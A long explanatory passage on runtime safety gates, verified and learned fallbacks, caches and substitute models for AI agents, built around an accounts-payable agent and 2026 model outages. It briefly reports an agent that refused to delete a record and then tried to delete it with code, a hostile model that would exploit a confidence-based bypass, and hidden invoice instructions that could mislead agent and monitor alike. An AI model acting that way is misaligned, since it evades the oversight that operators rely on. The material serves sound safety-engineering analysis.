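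The guarantee also needs a no-bypass rule. The model must have no other route to the machinery, and nothing it outputs may add an uncertified action to the certified set. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that breaks this rule by skipping certification when the model reports high confidence, which a hostile model would always do. Using the model's suggestions to remove actions from the set is harmless.

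If these conditions hold and the fallback has its own safety case, the chance of a violation during a run is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the current state is wrong at any point in the run. Each ε is the chance that the gate miscalculates the set at one step, and Σε is their sum. η is the risk that remains in the safety case for the fallback. If the gate's calculation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero. In that case, with Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the bound would be 1.1%.

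The formula has no term for the model, so the bound would still hold even if a company swapped in a hostile model halfway through a run. A worse model would only make the gate reject more proposals and the fallback run more often. Classic Simplex is a special case in which the gate knows the state exactly and makes no calculation errors, which leaves only η in the formula.

The proof covers only a single gate, so an agent with one gate for its bank and another for its mail server would need a further argument. Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that cannot distinguish between states requiring different decisions. Most importantly, they assume that somebody can already say which actions are safe in which state, and do not discuss how to work this out.

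### What is recoverable for payments and email?

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), still uses Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that contain large models. This is possible because physics determines what a vehicle can recover from. Physics sets no such limits for a company's money and correspondence, so somebody has to decide what counts as failure and what can undo it.

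*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) suggests defining failure by outcomes instead of by the agent's text. For a shopping assistant, failure might be a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. For the payables agent, it could be money the company can't get back from an account no clerk has confirmed. Email needs its own definition of failure, such as a false promise or a disclosure that a recipient has read. A state is recoverable if the fallback, acting alone, can still prevent failure.

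| State | Can the fallback still prevent the failure? |
|---|---|
| The agent has drafted a payment | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| The bank holds a scheduled payment | Yes, while there is time to cancel it |
| The bank has paid a confirmed account | This is not a failure as defined, though the amount may be wrong |
| The bank has paid an unconfirmed account | No, unless the bank or the recipient returns the money |
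| An email is waiting in a delayed outbox | Yes, by deleting it |
| The recipient has read the email | No; a correction can only limit the damage |

Scheduled payments are the closest parallel to the braking car. Suppose the bank accepts cancellations until 4 p.m., the fallback needs ten minutes to cancel everything, and the monitor checks the queue every hour on the hour. At 2 p.m. the agent can keep control, since the fallback will still have an hour to act at the next check. At 3 p.m. the fallback must take over and cancel every payment without a clerk's approval, even if nothing looks wrong, because the next check will come at the deadline. Checking every five minutes would let the agent keep control until 3:45.

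This only works because the bank holds the payments for a while. If the agent makes instant transfers to new accounts, the first bad payment takes the system out of the recoverable set before the simple controller has a chance to take over. The company then has to add a delay itself, for example by holding every payment to a new account for two days. Emails are also recoverable only if they are delayed, and the delay helps only if a person or program can spot the bad ones before they go out.

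The state must also include running totals. A gate that checks only the next payment against a $1,000 limit would allow forty payments of $900, for a total of $36,000.

Some harms can't be handled this way at all. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies ideas from robot control to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. A second component checks the model's replies against outside constraints and can filter, redirect or regenerate them. The paper does not offer absolute guarantees, because the system can't be sure of the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into checkable rules. An agent dealing with a supplier who is losing patience faces a milder version of the same problem.

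Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, propose Simplex-style interceptors for tool-using agents and call the transfer "non-trivial". They gave seven models, including the now dated GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four tasks involving patient and financial records. In one run, an agent refused to delete a patient's record, then read the database several times and tried to run code to delete the record. In another, an agent calculated an average profit correctly but kept repeating the calculation until it reached the turn limit.

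A gate can stop an action like the attempted deletion. The repeated calculation is harder for Simplex to catch, because each step is harmless and the system never leaves the recoverable set. Sha's sorting wrapper avoids this problem with a timer, and an agent needs one too. The layer that Yu and colleagues propose can force termination in such cases, and it also checks that the agent's actions match its stated intentions. They tested it only by simulating it on recorded runs, where it intercepted the violations they had observed and raised no false alarms on the legitimate task.

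### Does safety need three layers?

A gate on payments can check the account and the amount, but it may be unable to check whether the company still wants the payment. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer can cover everything, because the relevant information becomes available at different times.

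The paper's example is a care robot that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Before the robot observes anything, a user layer can check that the plan matches the request and follows the rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods. Once sensor data about the building is available, an operational layer can detect that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and block that visit. A functional layer acts only while the robot is moving, and can stop it if a resident steps into the corridor. Simplex and safety filters belong to this last layer.

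Each layer is guaranteed to meet its requirement with some probability. If each of the three succeeds 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, because the failure rates add up to at most 3%, even if the failures are related. At 95% per layer, the guarantee falls to 85%. Bensalem and colleagues stress that a stronger layer cannot make up for a gap in another.

The argument about timing is sound, but it doesn't show that an agent needs three separate programs. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could contain all three stages, but they object that nobody could then certify or audit the stages separately. Their benchmark evidence is weaker. They cite a test in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but acknowledge that such failures have several possible causes and do not prove the structural claim.

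They also say that a company must estimate the probabilities again whenever it changes the model. This is compatible with the bound from Wan and colleagues because the two groups measure different things. The bound covers the worst that any model could do through a gate that determines, independently of the model, which actions are safe. No gate can list in advance every plan that matches what a user meant, so a check on intent will let some bad plans through, and how many depends on which model wrote them. When the company installs a new model, the payables agent could therefore keep its guarantee against paying unconfirmed accounts, but the company would need a new estimate of how often the agent misunderstands a supplier.

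### A learned recovery policy

Like Simplex's defenders, Pandya and colleagues object to refusal as a default because an agent that does nothing can cause a crash. But their fallback, ReGuard, is itself a small language model, with about a billion parameters. They trained it to predict whether failure is still avoidable and to choose actions that avoid it.

ReGuard is trained in a simulator where each state has a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it does its best to stay safe from then on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each possible action. When it protects another agent, it allows actions with a positive value and replaces the others with its own choice. ReGuard therefore uses the Simplex switching rule, but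 relies on a learned estimate instead of a proof.

In a simulated driving task, ReGuard chose steering commands from a text description of the road. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal thinking and no special training, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. A comparison system with direct access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, which means much of the remaining difficulty lay in the task. In a shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under $50. The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of them, and the model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five.

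Pandya and colleagues paired a monitor that looked only one step ahead with a recovery policy that drove well when it was always in control. The pair did little better than the unprotected agent because the monitor raised the alarm too late to recover. ReGuard did better because its monitor and recovery policy were trained together. This supports Sha's view that a monitor has to account for what its particular fallback can do.

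ReGuard, however, is not good enough as a last line of defense. A failure rate of 18.8% is far too high for a car. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail. It needs a simulator that reports safety outcomes reliably, which few office tasks have. It also reads the same kind of text as the agent it protects, so an instruction hidden in an invoice might mislead both.

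A learned policy could still be useful inside a verified design. Black-Box Simplex allows any controller, including a neural network, to generate recovery plans, because the decision module checks each plan before relying on it. ReGuard could generate plans for such a module to check, but only for tasks where somebody has an accurate model of the consequences. Such a model is realistic for a budget or a payment queue, but hardly realistic for a conversation.

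### A verified fallback for the accounts-payable agent

For the payables agent, a plain program can do the job. It runs on its own server, calls no model, and has a bank credential that the agent can't use. It reads approvals and confirmed accounts from a copy of the ledger that the agent can't change. While the agent is trusted, it may schedule payments with a hold and write to suppliers freely. When an operator or a monitor triggers the fallback, the program does the following:

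1. It revokes the agent's credentials and freezes its outbox.
2. It cancels scheduled payments that have no clerk's approval, starting with those closest to the bank's deadline.
3. It continues to pay approved invoices, but only if the account has been on the confirmed list for at least 30 days, the amount matches the approval, nobody has paid the invoice already, and the day's total stays under a cap.
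4. It sends each supplier who writes one fixed reply, which promises an answer from a member of staff and contains no information about payments.
5. It puts everything else in a queue for the clerks and telephones one of them when an invoice is a day from being due.

The switch is latched, so only a person can return control to the agent.

The program is small enough for a model checker, a tool that explores every state a design can reach. The company would want to use one to prove that the program never pays an unconfirmed account, never pays an invoice twice and never exceeds the cap, even after a crash and a restart. For Sha's other requirements, engineers have to show separately that the agent cannot alter the program or its data, and that all the cancellations finish before the deadline when the bank's system is slow. No proof about the company's own software can guarantee the cancellations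 if the bank's system is down.

The fallback can pay out at most $100,000 before staff review it, because it has a cap of $50,000 a day and the review happens within two days. All of that money would go to accounts that clerks confirmed at least a month earlier.

But the proof only shows that the program follows its rules. If a fraudster persuaded a clerk to confirm a false account six weeks ago, the fallback will pay it. Similarly, if the agent has been misreading invoices for a month and hurried clerks have approved the wrong amounts, those amounts are in the ledger copy too, and the fallback will pay them. Keeping the agent's entries separate from the clerks' own would help only if the clerks compared amounts with the original invoices.

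The fallback also becomes less useful over time. It can't read invoices that arrive after the switch, so it runs out of approved payments and leaves more of the work to the clerks. It can't add a new supplier or decide to pay a struggling one early. It also can't tell a supplier why a payment is late, because no program that can understand the question and write a true answer is simple enough to verify.

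## The case for continuing with stored answers or another model

People who run websites and customer services worry most about a service that stops responding, and they argue that an older or plainer answer often does less harm than no answer. Many of the requests they handle don't need a verified controller or even a working model. If a supplier asks when the office opens, for example, yesterday's answer will almost certainly do. Their fallback either serves a stored answer or passes the request to a substitute model.

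Suppose a correct fallback answer does no harm, a wrong one does harm *W*, and giving no answer does harm *N*. If the fallback is wrong with probability *p*, answering is better on average whenever *p* × *W* is less than *N*. A supplier who gets the wrong opening hours wastes a trip, which is perhaps five times as bad as having to phone, so the fallback is worth using if it is wrong less than 20% of the time. A payment to the wrong account might do a thousand times as much harm as a day's delay, so the fallback would have to be wrong less than once in a thousand payments, which few people would promise about a model they had just switched to.

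### How answer caches work

An answer cache stores each reply under a key and returns it when the same key comes up again. An exact-match cache computes the key from the full text of the request, so changing a single character prevents a match. The key has to cover everything the answer depends on, including the system prompt and, for questions about an account, who is asking. Agents seldom repeat a request exactly, because each request usually contains the whole conversation so far. Exact matching therefore works best for the first question in a conversation.

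A similarity cache (or semantic cache) also matches rephrased questions. A small model turns each question into a list of numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. If a new question's list is close enough to an old one's, the cache returns the old answer. "What are your hours?" and "When are you open?" can then get the same answer.

But "Has invoice 4471 been paid?" is also very close to "Has invoice 4417 been paid?", and the answers may be opposite. A stricter threshold would reject some of these pairs, but also useful rephrasings. It is safer to use similarity only for answers that are the same for everyone, and to require an exact match on the supplier and invoice number for everything else. The small model also has to be running during the outage, which is doubtful if it comes from the provider that is down.

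The web already has a rule for serving old answers during a failure. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) describes stale-if-error, an instruction that a server can attach to a response. In the paper's example, the response is fresh for 600 seconds, and a cache may use it for another 1,200 seconds if an error occurs. If the cache requests a new copy after 900 seconds and the server fails, it returns the old one. Once the copy is more than 1,800 seconds old, the cache has to pass on the error. The cache should also mark any stale copy it returns with its age and a warning.

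Nottingham's rule counts only four codes as errors (500, 502, 503 and 504), all for server-side failures. An agent needs a longer list. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, requests for it returned code 404 ("not found"). A cache that applied Nottingham's definition would have passed that error on instead of serving a stored answer.

A degraded model is a worse problem for a cache because it produces no error. Its answers arrive with code 200, which means success, and the cache stores them in place of the good ones. Operators can guard against this by keeping dated versions of each answer, so they can restore one from before the decline.

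How long an answer stays usable depends on how often the facts change. If the office changes its hours twice a year at random times, the chance that an answer is out of date after *t* days is 1 − *e*^(−2*t*/365). That is about 0.5% after a day and 4% after a week, and it reaches the 20% limit after roughly 40 days. Real opening hours tend to change on dates the company knows in advance, such as public holidays, so a fixed expiry date would be better than a countdown.

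### Storing an answer and replaying an action

The payables agent receives requests that call for quite different rules.

| Request | May the cache answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "When are you open?" | Yes, until the next planned change | The answer is the same for everyone, and a mistake costs little |
| "Has my invoice been paid?" | Only for the same supplier and invoice, and with a timestamp | The next payment run may change the answer |
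| "Send the payment" | Never | The request calls for an action, and no stored text can perform it correctly |

Suppose the agent tells a supplier at 2 p.m. on Tuesday that the company has not paid invoice 4471, and the company pays it at 4 p.m. If the agent repeats the stored answer at 5 p.m., it will be wrong unless it includes the original time: "As of 2 p.m. on Tuesday, we had not paid invoice 4471." The time also lets the supplier see that the answer may be out of date.

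A "paid" answer stays accurate much longer than a "not paid" one. "We paid it on 3 June" remains true even if the bank later returns the money, although it would then be misleading. A sensible cache would therefore discard every "not paid" answer when a payment run starts and keep the "paid" ones. Avoiding the cache would be better still in this case, because ordinary code can find the invoice number in the email, check that the sender is the right supplier, look up the status in the ledger and put it into a template. The stored answer is useful mainly when the ledger is also unavailable.

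The third request is different because an agent's model often produces a tool call instead of a sentence. Suppose a clerk types "Pay invoice 4471", the agent pays it, and the cache stores the model's output. If the cache stored the closing message, the next identical request gets the reply "I have paid invoice 4471", although the agent has paid nothing this time. If it stored the tool call, the software may run the call again and pay the supplier twice. A shorter cache lifetime doesn't help, because even a one-second-old entry can cause either problem.

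An idempotency key identifies one particular payment, but a cache in front of the model only compares the text of requests. If a clerk types the same request twice, the cache can't distinguish a mistaken repeat from a new installment on the same invoice.

The cache should not store approvals either, because a clerk may have withdrawn them. Even a cache limited to answers needs protection, because it can leak one supplier's details to another or keep an answer that an attacker planted.

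### Anthropic's switch from Fable to Opus

When no stored answer fits, a substitute model can write a new one. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous uses of the model, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model from the Claude Opus line can answer it.

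Anthropic makes much the same argument for falling back from Fable to Opus. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company calls an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The fallback also let Anthropic release Fable sooner. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months. By August it had retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

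The same reasoning applies to other monitors. If a false alarm only leads to a somewhat weaker answer, the operator can use a monitor that raises more false alarms, which the designers of Auto GCAS could not do.

Anthropic's apps switch models by default when a classifier blocks a request. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app then runs the blocked request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users who want the app to fail closed can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

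Developers who use Fable through the API get no fallback by default. In Anthropic's launch guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that fallback can't be turned on for a whole account, so developers have to include it in every request. They can easily forget it in retry buttons and in code that continues after a tool call, because these often build their own requests.

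Without a fallback, a request blocked before any output returns an empty reply with the stop reason "refusal" and HTTP status code 200, which signals success. Monitoring that counts errors will miss this, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* points out. A poorly written program may also treat the empty reply as permission, as Gemini CLI's policy check did.

With fallback turned on, the developer can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose one according to the type of risk. The response includes the name of the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. If a classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed answer, the substitute continues from the text already sent, but it doesn't receive Fable's private reasoning or any unfinished tool call. For the payables agent, the substitute would not receive an unfinished payment order and would have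 to prepare the payment again.

Later turns go straight to the substitute for about an hour, because the classifiers would probably block the same conversation again. Anthropic does not guarantee this routing, so the developer's software has to work even if Fable gets another turn within that hour. Turns that go straight to the substitute carry no marker, since no model has just refused, so a program that checks only for markers will wrongly treat Fable as active again.

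Agents often start subagents to handle parts of a task, and each subagent switches models separately. Bricken and colleagues explain that if one subagent gets a refusal, it moves to Opus while the others stay on Fable. Each subagent's own calls need the fallback setting too. Two models can therefore work on a single job, and the person reading the final result may not know which model produced which parts.

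Anthropic still uses this design in December 2026. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 visibly switch to another model in the same way, but attempts to extract their internal reasoning are refused and no other model answers. Many flagged cybersecurity and biology questions to the newest general model also go to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

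Anthropic's system switches models because a request is risky, not because the model has become untrustworthy. Fable is working normally when the switch happens, and Opus takes over because it would be less useful to an attacker. If Fable is overloaded or its server fails, the API returns an error as usual. Even if Fable were degraded or compromised, a harmless question about an invoice would not trigger the classifiers. The system is therefore good evidence that one model can take over a conversation from another, but little evidence about when to stop trusting a model.

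### From hidden degradation to visible switching

At launch, Anthropic treated requests about developing advanced language models differently. The system card, a long technical document published with the model, described safeguards that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on these requests, such as those about building training infrastructure or designing specialized chips. Users would not be told that they were getting less effective help. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

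Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Its developer account announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. The announcement, copied in frb1's post *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, also explained why Anthropic had first hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. The company could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reported that the company told WIRED it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

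Anthropic had real reasons for hiding the safeguard, but hidden degradation is about the worst behavior an agent's operator could face. The model keeps answering, but its answers are worse and its maker has deliberately removed the signs. An engineer whose training code kept failing might spend days looking for a mistake in the prompt. With a visible switch, the engineer could see the label and then ask a different model or do the work by hand.

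### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models remained available.

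Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script got a cheerful reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59. The error message contained an instruction to use Opus 4.8, but the API did not send his request to that model.

By contrast, the newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions in Anthropic's apps started on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8. People opening a new chat had a substitute at once. But if an agent was halfway through a task using Fable through the API, its next call returned an error unless its developer had written code to switch models.

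The setting for refusals would not have helped, because it responds only to a classifier block. Buying the same model through Amazon's cloud service did not help either, because Amazon withdrew Fable 5 for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned on 1 July. The restored service included a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), those requests went to Opus 4.8. A team that had used Opus as a stopgap for 19 days might therefore still have received some responses from Opus after access returned.

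The suspension is better evidence for substitute models than the classifier system is, because the main model was actually unavailable. The suspension also lasted much longer than most outages. A payables agent that denied every action for 19 days would have missed many due dates, and few stored answers about payments would still have been useful by the end. Another model could have read new invoices and drafted payments throughout.

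It also shows that a substitute must be kept up to date. On 15 June, while Fable was still unavailable, Anthropic retired the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and Claude Marketplaces warned that API calls to them would return errors. A company that had chosen one of them as its backup a year earlier and had not checked it since would have had no working model.

### Carrying the conversation across

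A substitute model can't continue a conversation it hasn't seen. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, measured how much this matters when one provider fails and another takes over. They wrote 150 artificial conversations in which the user mentions a fact at the start, such as a preference for Thai food, then talks about other things and finally asks about that fact. The main model was GPT-4o mini and the substitute was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. When the last question arrived, the test software simulated a failure and sent the question to the substitute.

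Pandey and Singh ran the set five times, giving 750 failovers. When the software forwarded the full conversation, the second model recalled the fact in 744 cases, or 99.2%. In the other six, the model had received the history but left out a detail, such as the day in a date. When the software forwarded only the last question, the model never recalled the fact.

The comparison is much less impressive than its numbers make it seem. The losing version fails because Pandey and Singh wrote a line of code that discards the conversation history, and a model that sees only the last question can only guess the user's favorite food. They call discarding the history the industry standard, but their own review describes LiteLLM as forwarding "the identical request" and Portkey as retrying with the same data. Each request in the interface they used contains the full conversation, so forwarding it unchanged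 would preserve the history. Pandey and Singh also work for Metriqual, which operates a gateway of the kind they recommend.

ContinuityBench still provides evidence that a model can find a fact in a short conversation that another model began. That is useful, but an agent may also have to hand over tool calls and half-finished payments, which the benchmark doesn't include. Its conversations run to at most 11 messages. Its 750 trials also repeat the same 150 conversations at the models' least random setting, so the margin of error that Pandey and Singh report is probably too narrow.

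The two failures they ran into while building the test are more instructive. An early version of the test software kept all the conversation histories in one shared store. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time. With 100, the share of preserved facts fell to about 28%, because several conversations were changing the store at once and the second model received pieces of other conversations. Giving each conversation its own copy fixed the problem. The bug was in the test software, but any gateway that stores histories could have it. A payables agent with the same bug could tell one supplier about another's invoices.

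The other failure was a retry storm. Pandey and Singh tried using the free version of Google's Gemini as a backup, with a limit of 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations switched to it at once, most of their requests were refused and retried exactly two seconds later. A hundred requests every two seconds is 3,000 a minute, or 200 times the limit. Because the requests kept arriving at the same time, the limit never reset, and eventually the gateway crashed.

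Their remedy was exponential backoff with jitter, which roughly doubles the wait after each attempt and adds a random fraction of a second so that the retries don't all arrive together. After attempt *a*, counting from zero, the software waits 2^*a* seconds plus up to one more, with a maximum of 30. The first three waits are therefore between 1 and 2 seconds, 2 and 3 seconds, and 4 and 5 seconds.

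Pandey and Singh call backoff, or spacing out retries, "necessary and sufficient" to solve the problem, which goes too far. At 15 requests a minute, a backup needs almost seven minutes to serve 100 conversations, however the software spaces the retries. Their software gave up after five attempts, or little more than half a minute. The final experiment used only Claude as the backup, so it never tested backoff against Gemini's limit. Backoff keeps retries from making an overload worse, but the backup still needs enough capacity. Anthropic gives similar advice about its own system, which returns a refusal for a flagged request if the substitute model is too busy.

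A substitute model from the same company may fail along with the main model. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Opus 5 failed alongside Fable 5.1 for nearly three hours on 3 September 2026. A substitute from another company avoids some shared failures, but that company then receives the forwarded history, which raises a privacy question.

### When the substitute is worse

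Critics object that users may not notice they are getting weaker answers. A label helps someone reading a chat, but many agents run unattended. Some products also switch models against the user's wishes. According to a reply in *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, "the usual silent fallback" is to the default model, Composer, which takes over whenever the chosen model is unavailable and can't be fully disabled by users.

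Ordinary software can solve this by recording which model produced each answer. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does this. Without this record, a researcher could publish a score for Fable that was partly based on Opus's answers. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that usage statistics will also be wrong if they rely on which model the developer requested instead of which one answered.

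The payables agent should show beside each payment which model drafted it. A clerk who sees "drafted by the substitute" knows to check the account number and the amount more carefully. This works for an outage of a few days, but after three weeks the clerk may well have stopped noticing the label.

Prompts and tools cause a less visible problem. Developers adjust an agent's instructions until one model follows them reliably, but another model may interpret them differently. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by rejecting a request in advance if it uses a feature that a named substitute doesn't support. Anthropic also restricts which models can take over. For example, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may replace Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

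These checks show that the substitute can accept the request, but not how well it will handle it. Suppose the payables agent's instructions tell it to "hold anything unusual". The main model might hold an invoice because the supplier has just changed its bank account, while the substitute checks only for unusual amounts. Both models return well-formed drafts, so the software raises no alarm. The company can discover the difference only by giving both models the same invoices and comparing the results, preferably before an outage.

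There is also a security objection. Sun, Chen and Li (2026) found in *When Efficiency Backfires* that hostile inputs can steer systems made of several models toward the weaker ones.

A company can address much of this by giving the substitute less power than the main model. The substitute could read invoices, draft payments and answer general questions, while a clerk approves each payment and every email that promises money. The gate on payments can stay unchanged. During the June suspension, such a company would have needed more clerk hours, but it could have kept paying its suppliers.

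The substitute model has to be ready before the failure. Somebody has to reserve capacity with the second provider, check that it still offers the chosen model, and run a set of old invoices through the model after every change to the prompts. A company that does this once a week will usually find a broken substitute within days. If it waits for an outage, its first test will be on live invoices, where mistakes could affect suppliers.

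## The case against a separate fallback mode

A company may test its substitute model every week but still depend on it only in emergencies. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, thinks such arrangements are usually a mistake. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, he explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback.

His simplest example is a program that runs out of memory. A programmer could write a second way of getting memory, perhaps from slower disk storage, to use only when the first fails. This is hard to test, because faking the error doesn't reproduce everything else that goes wrong on a machine with no memory left. The second method may fail too. If it works, it slows the program down on a machine that is already short of memory, and other programs may be competing for the same disk. Years may pass before any customer's machine runs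 this code. By then its programmers have probably forgotten how it works, and any bug will be harder to fix.

Gabrielson argues that these problems get worse when a service runs on many machines. There are more combinations of failures to test, and it is hard to simulate an overload realistically. In Amazon's experience, fallbacks have often made outages wider and longer.

Gabrielson also asks why anyone would switch to a worse mechanism when something has already gone wrong. In his view, if the second mechanism were good enough, the company would use it all the time. This is the weakest part of his argument, because the alternative to a weaker model during an outage is often no model at all. He accepts this outside computing. When an airport's display boards fail, he says, staff have to write flight information on whiteboards, even though whiteboards are hard to read and staff make mistakes.

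### The Amazon outage of about 2001

Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began showing how quickly the company could ship each product. The shipping speeds came from a supply chain database, which couldn't keep up because some pages listed 25 or more products. Amazon's engineers added a cache to each web server, a separate program that stored recent answers. If the cache failed, the web server queried the database directly.

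An example with invented figures illustrates why this was dangerous. Suppose 100 web servers each need 250 shipping speeds a second, and the caches supply 98% of them. The database then receives 500 queries a second. If one cache fails, it receives 745, which it can probably handle. If all the caches fail, it receives 25,000, or 50 times its normal load.

The real fallback worked for several months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, and the outage spread in four steps:

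1. Every web server began querying the database directly.
2. The load locked up the database.
3. The web servers' processes all got stuck waiting for the database, so none of them could serve any page and the entire website went down.
4. Amazon's fulfillment centers, which pack and ship orders, needed the same database. They stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

Without the fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no shipping speeds. Gabrielson points out that simulating a cache failure would not have revealed the problem, because it took failures on many machines to cause it. In the invented example, a test with one broken cache would have passed.

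Automatic protection can still make outages worse. On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in one region. OpenAI (2026) reported that services had begun to recover by 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, when the provider's automatic defenses against denial-of-service attacks caused a second wave of disruption. Full recovery took until 2:26 p.m. This is a single outage, and people seldom write about fallbacks that work, so it is weak evidence of how often fallback does more harm than good.

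Agents can overload a backup in the same way as Amazon's web servers did, as the retry storm in ContinuityBench showed.

### Alternatives that run all the time

Amazon would usually rather make the normal path more reliable than write a second one. For programs that must survive a memory shortage, its engineers reserve all the memory at startup, so the program never has to allocate more. A company with a payables agent can likewise reserve model capacity in advance and let ordinary code handle requests that don't need a model, but it can't repair its provider's data center if that fails.

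Another option is to return the error to the person or program that made the request. Many of AWS's own tools retry automatically when they receive an error. For the payables agent, the request might come from a scheduling program, which can try again in ten minutes, or from a clerk, who can see that an invoice is due today. Either may be better able to decide what to do than code deep inside the agent.

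Retries need limits, however, because if three layers of software each make three attempts, one failing request can become 27. Gabrielson warns that retries can themselves become a fallback when a service goes months without needing many, so his team monitors how often they happen.

A service can also avoid some failures by getting data before it needs it. Programs on Amazon's rented servers use credentials that change regularly. Amazon sends new ones to each server ahead of time, and they stay valid for many hours, so the programs keep working if the delivery system breaks. The payables company could similarly send its payment gate a list of approved invoices and confirmed accounts every morning.

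Long-lived credentials are safer in the gate than in the agent, because whoever takes over the model can use any credentials the agent holds. If the agent has only its five-minute pass and the service that issues passes goes down, the agent stops, but the gate can still send payments that clerks have approved.

Gabrielson suggests turning fallback into failover. A service runs both mechanisms continuously and treats their answers as equally valid, for example by choosing between them at random. The payables company could send half its invoices to one provider's model and half to another's every working day. If one model failed, the software would send all the invoices to the other. Clerks would find out within days if either model had trouble with a certain kind of invoice, and developers would have to keep both sets of prompts up to date.

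This approach requires each provider to have enough spare capacity to handle all the work. Both models must also be good enough for everyday use, so the company can't keep a much weaker model in reserve as its failover.

A further step is to send every request to both models and use the first answer. This costs more, but an outage of one model adds no load to the other, which already receives every request. The method works well for reading invoices. With payments, it could pay a supplier twice unless the gate recognizes both requests as the same payment.

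### When backups fail together

Failover helps only to the extent that the two providers fail at different times. If each is down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down at the same time 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.

If 10% of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, that cause alone takes both down 0.1% of the time. Each provider is also down for other reasons 0.9% of the time, and those outages overlap by chance about 0.008% of the time (0.9% × 0.9%). In total, both are down about 0.108% of the time, nearly 11 times the figure for independent outages. The table converts these percentages into time without any working provider.

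| Providers | Per year, if outages are independent | Per year, if all share 10% of their downtime |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| Two | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| Three | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

A third provider would eliminate nearly all the remaining downtime if outages were independent, but less than an hour of it a year if they had a shared cause. In that case, the company would do better to look for the cause, which might be a cloud region, a network or the company's own gateway, through which all the requests pass.

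An outage at OpenAI on 2 June 2026 shows how a shared cause can also mislead an agent. According to OpenAI, a configuration change made an internal service connect repeatedly to a backend that several products shared. This degraded ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API that other companies' software uses. The system that limits Codex requests was also affected, and wrongly rejected some of them with code 429 ("too many requests"). Software normally responds to this code by waiting and trying again, but in this case switching to another provider would have been better.

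### The outages of 3 September 2026

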